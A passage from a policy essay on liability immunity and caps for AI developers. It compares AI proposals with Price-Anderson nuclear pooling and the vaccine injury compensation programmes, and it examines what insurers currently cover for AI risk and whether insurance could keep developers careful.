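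Some supporters of the Act say it is not a subsidy, since no accident has ever exceeded the cap. Heyes replies that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him even if he never crashed. Similarly, immunity from catastrophic claims is worth something to an AI developer from the day it takes effect, but calculating how much would require tested estimates of accident risk, which nobody has.

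### Whether the cap makes reactors less safe

Suppose a reactor accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner's share for the reactor that caused the accident is the same as for any other, 1 percent of the damage. In Shavell's model, an owner who thought only about that bill would spend a dollar on care only if it prevented more than $100 of harm. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that pooling gives owners no financial reason to consider the particular dangers of their own plant or its location.

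Nuclear plant owners have reasons besides liability to be careful, because a meltdown also destroys their own plant. Even a lesser accident can shut a plant for months, and a researcher writing for the LSE (2014) argued that the risk of losing profits gives owners an incentive to manage plants safely. But owners gain little from precautions that protect only the neighbours, such as building farther from a city.

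Pooling might also encourage owners to police each other, since one careless plant could cost them all money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case it took warnings that had been ignored to a utility's board and the NRC, and two senior executives were dismissed as a result. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, considers the theory interesting but "far from proven", and points to near misses at American reactors since Three Mile Island.

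Heyes found little or no hard evidence on how the liability cap affects safety. The NRC also regulates every nuclear plant, so the industry's record can't show how careful owners with capped liability would be without a regulator.

### A tax on every vaccine dose

In the late 1970s and 1980s, a surge of lawsuits over childhood vaccines led some manufacturers to leave the market and others to raise their prices. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), people who believe a vaccine injured them can seek payment from a federal fund without proving that anyone was negligent. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, claimants usually don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Someone who loses every appeal may still be able to sue, with some limits.

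Manufacturers finance the fund through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Since 1988 the programme has decided 26,670 petitions and compensated almost exactly half, paying about $5.6 billion in total, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). (HRSA is the federal health agency that helps run the programme.)

The main complaint is that decisions take two to three years on average. Petitions averaged 466 a year in the decade to 2014 and have averaged 1,238 a year since, but the law still allows only eight special masters, the court officers who decide them. Lack of money does not cause the delay, since the fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and earned more that year from interest than from the tax. The programme also limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000 and pays $250,000 for a death (HRSA, 2025).

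The tax gives manufacturers no incentive to be careful, because a company whose vaccine injures twice as many people pays the same amount per dose. Regulators provide that incentive instead. The programme covers only vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration has approved and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. A manufacturer that lost the approval or the recommendation would probably lose most of its sales. Frontier AI developers need no comparable approval before they release a model.

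Congress was less generous to people injured by Covid vaccines. A 2005 law gives manufacturers immunity during public health emergencies and sends injured people to a separate programme, which depends on annual funding from Congress. The programme has no judges or hearings and does not pay claimants' lawyers. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 claims over Covid vaccines and found 95 of them eligible, or 1.4 percent. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but KFF attributes the gap between the two programmes largely to their different rules. Victims therefore cannot judge what a promise of compensation is worth until they know the standard of proof and who decides claims.

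### What AI proposals offer the victims

Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 requires developers to buy insurance or pay into a fund in return for immunity, and the White House's March framework doesn't propose either requirement.

Insurance and funds appear mainly in proposals that keep developers liable. Weil would require insurance and send part of any punitive damages to a safety fund. Erdélyi and Erdélyi modelled their guarantee scheme on those that protect bank customers, and intended it as a backup to ordinary lawsuits.

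Trout's 2024 proposal most closely resembles Price-Anderson. A developer would be strictly liable for a "critical AI occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could not sue anyone else for it. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability at an amount well above what it could pay by itself.

| Scheme | Who pays the victim | What the protected company pays | Check before use |
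|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners, up to the cap | Premiums, plus an equal share after a large accident | Federal licence |
| Childhood vaccine programme | A trust fund | A fixed tax per dose | Federal approval and recommendation |
| Covid vaccine programme | The federal budget | Nothing | Listing in an emergency declaration |
| RISE Act (proposed) | The professional, if at fault | Nothing | Published documents |
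| SB 3444 (proposed) | Another party, if at fault | Nothing | A published protocol that the developer writes |
| Trout's plan (proposed) | The developer's insurer, up to the cap | Premiums | Inspection by the insurer |

A fund for AI would need a definition of the harm it covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which examines nuclear compensation as a model for AI, warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A nuclear meltdown is easy to recognise, but if a criminal uses a chatbot for one step of a poisoning, an insurer could argue that the AI did not cause the deaths.

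### Shielding only the largest disasters

Defenders of immunity for catastrophes argue that no company can insure against them. They are partly right. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that any one company could assemble at most about $20 billion in commercial liability cover.

SB 3444's immunity, however, would have begun at $1 billion of property damage. If a model caused a blackout that did $1.5 billion of damage, an immune developer would pay nothing, even though insurers could cover the loss. Under a cap like Price-Anderson's, the victims would recover the full amount, and victims of a $90 billion disaster would still share $16.3 billion. The limits of insurance are therefore a reason to cap liability near the point where cover runs out, not to grant immunity below it.

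A company without insurance is not always judgment-proof, either. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so an extra $20 billion bill would be very unlikely to bankrupt them. He thought it could bankrupt many of the start-ups, though Anthropic is now worth far more than the $60 billion he reported.

Critics reply that financial incentives matter most for catastrophes, since customers put little pressure on a developer over harm to strangers. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share, and that young companies tend to have overconfident founders. He concludes that outside pressure could help most with catastrophic risks to strangers, the same risks for which SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability.

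His analysis also counts against relying on lawsuits alone. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for an accident. If he is right, a catastrophe shield would make developers less careful, but by less than critics fear, because the threat of liability had little effect on them anyway. His remedy, like Weil's, is compulsory insurance, which makes developers pay for the danger in advance.

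The size of the cap is a problem for his plan. In 2024, he suggested that raising a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers any more careful. But he later estimated that commercial insurers could cover only a tenth of that amount. He expects the government to insure what the market can't, so taxpayers would bear most of the loss from the worst disasters.

### What insurers cover in 2026

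Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks while others sell policies designed for them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies on January 1, 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

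New insurance policies cover specific AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and other insurers cover false output, copyright claims or fraud that uses faked video. The largest policy limit Leung and colleagues list is $50 million, a twentieth of SB 3444's property-damage threshold.

Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 combinations of threat and product. They advertised cover for 53 percent of these and excluded 20 percent, and their position on the rest was unclear. Leung and colleagues worked mainly from public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so they treat the 53 percent as an upper bound.

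A search found no public insurance product that covers the case where one widely used model fails and many insured businesses suffer losses at once. An invented example shows why that case is so hard to insure. An insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 1 in 500. If the losses instead come from a shared model that fails for every client at once, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

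When insurers exclude AI from liability policies, a developer's immunity costs everyone else more. If the factory in the ammonia case had such an exclusion, it would have to pay the neighbour from its own funds. A large manufacturer could probably afford that, but a small one might go bankrupt, and the neighbour would again be left with most of the loss.

### Whether insurers could keep developers careful

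Insurers can reduce the harm their customers do by inspecting them, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover them, or making customers pay the first part of any loss. But insurance can also make customers less careful. Trout collects cases of both kinds. Some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged superficial compliance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI liability insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

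Trout expects insurers to do best under a narrow mandate that requires a few large developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. With no competitors, the insurer would not have to cut its premiums or relax its inspections to keep customers. A developer could not use an insurer it owned alone, because it would then be inspecting itself. He doubts that such an insurer would emerge unless the law required it.

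The nuclear industry's experience suggests that joint insurance can work, but its utilities mostly served separate territories and had little to lose by showing each other their mistakes. AI developers compete directly and might resist inspections by a body that their rivals partly own. The insurer would also have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so it would depend on the developers for much of its information.

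None of this works for a completely immune developer, which has no liability to insure. The only insurers involved would be those of the businesses that use its model. They could refuse to cover a hospital or factory whose AI supplier had failed an audit, and the developer would lose sales. But they would care only about harms for which their own customers could be sued, so no insurer would press the developer to make its chatbot less useful to a criminal planning an attack.
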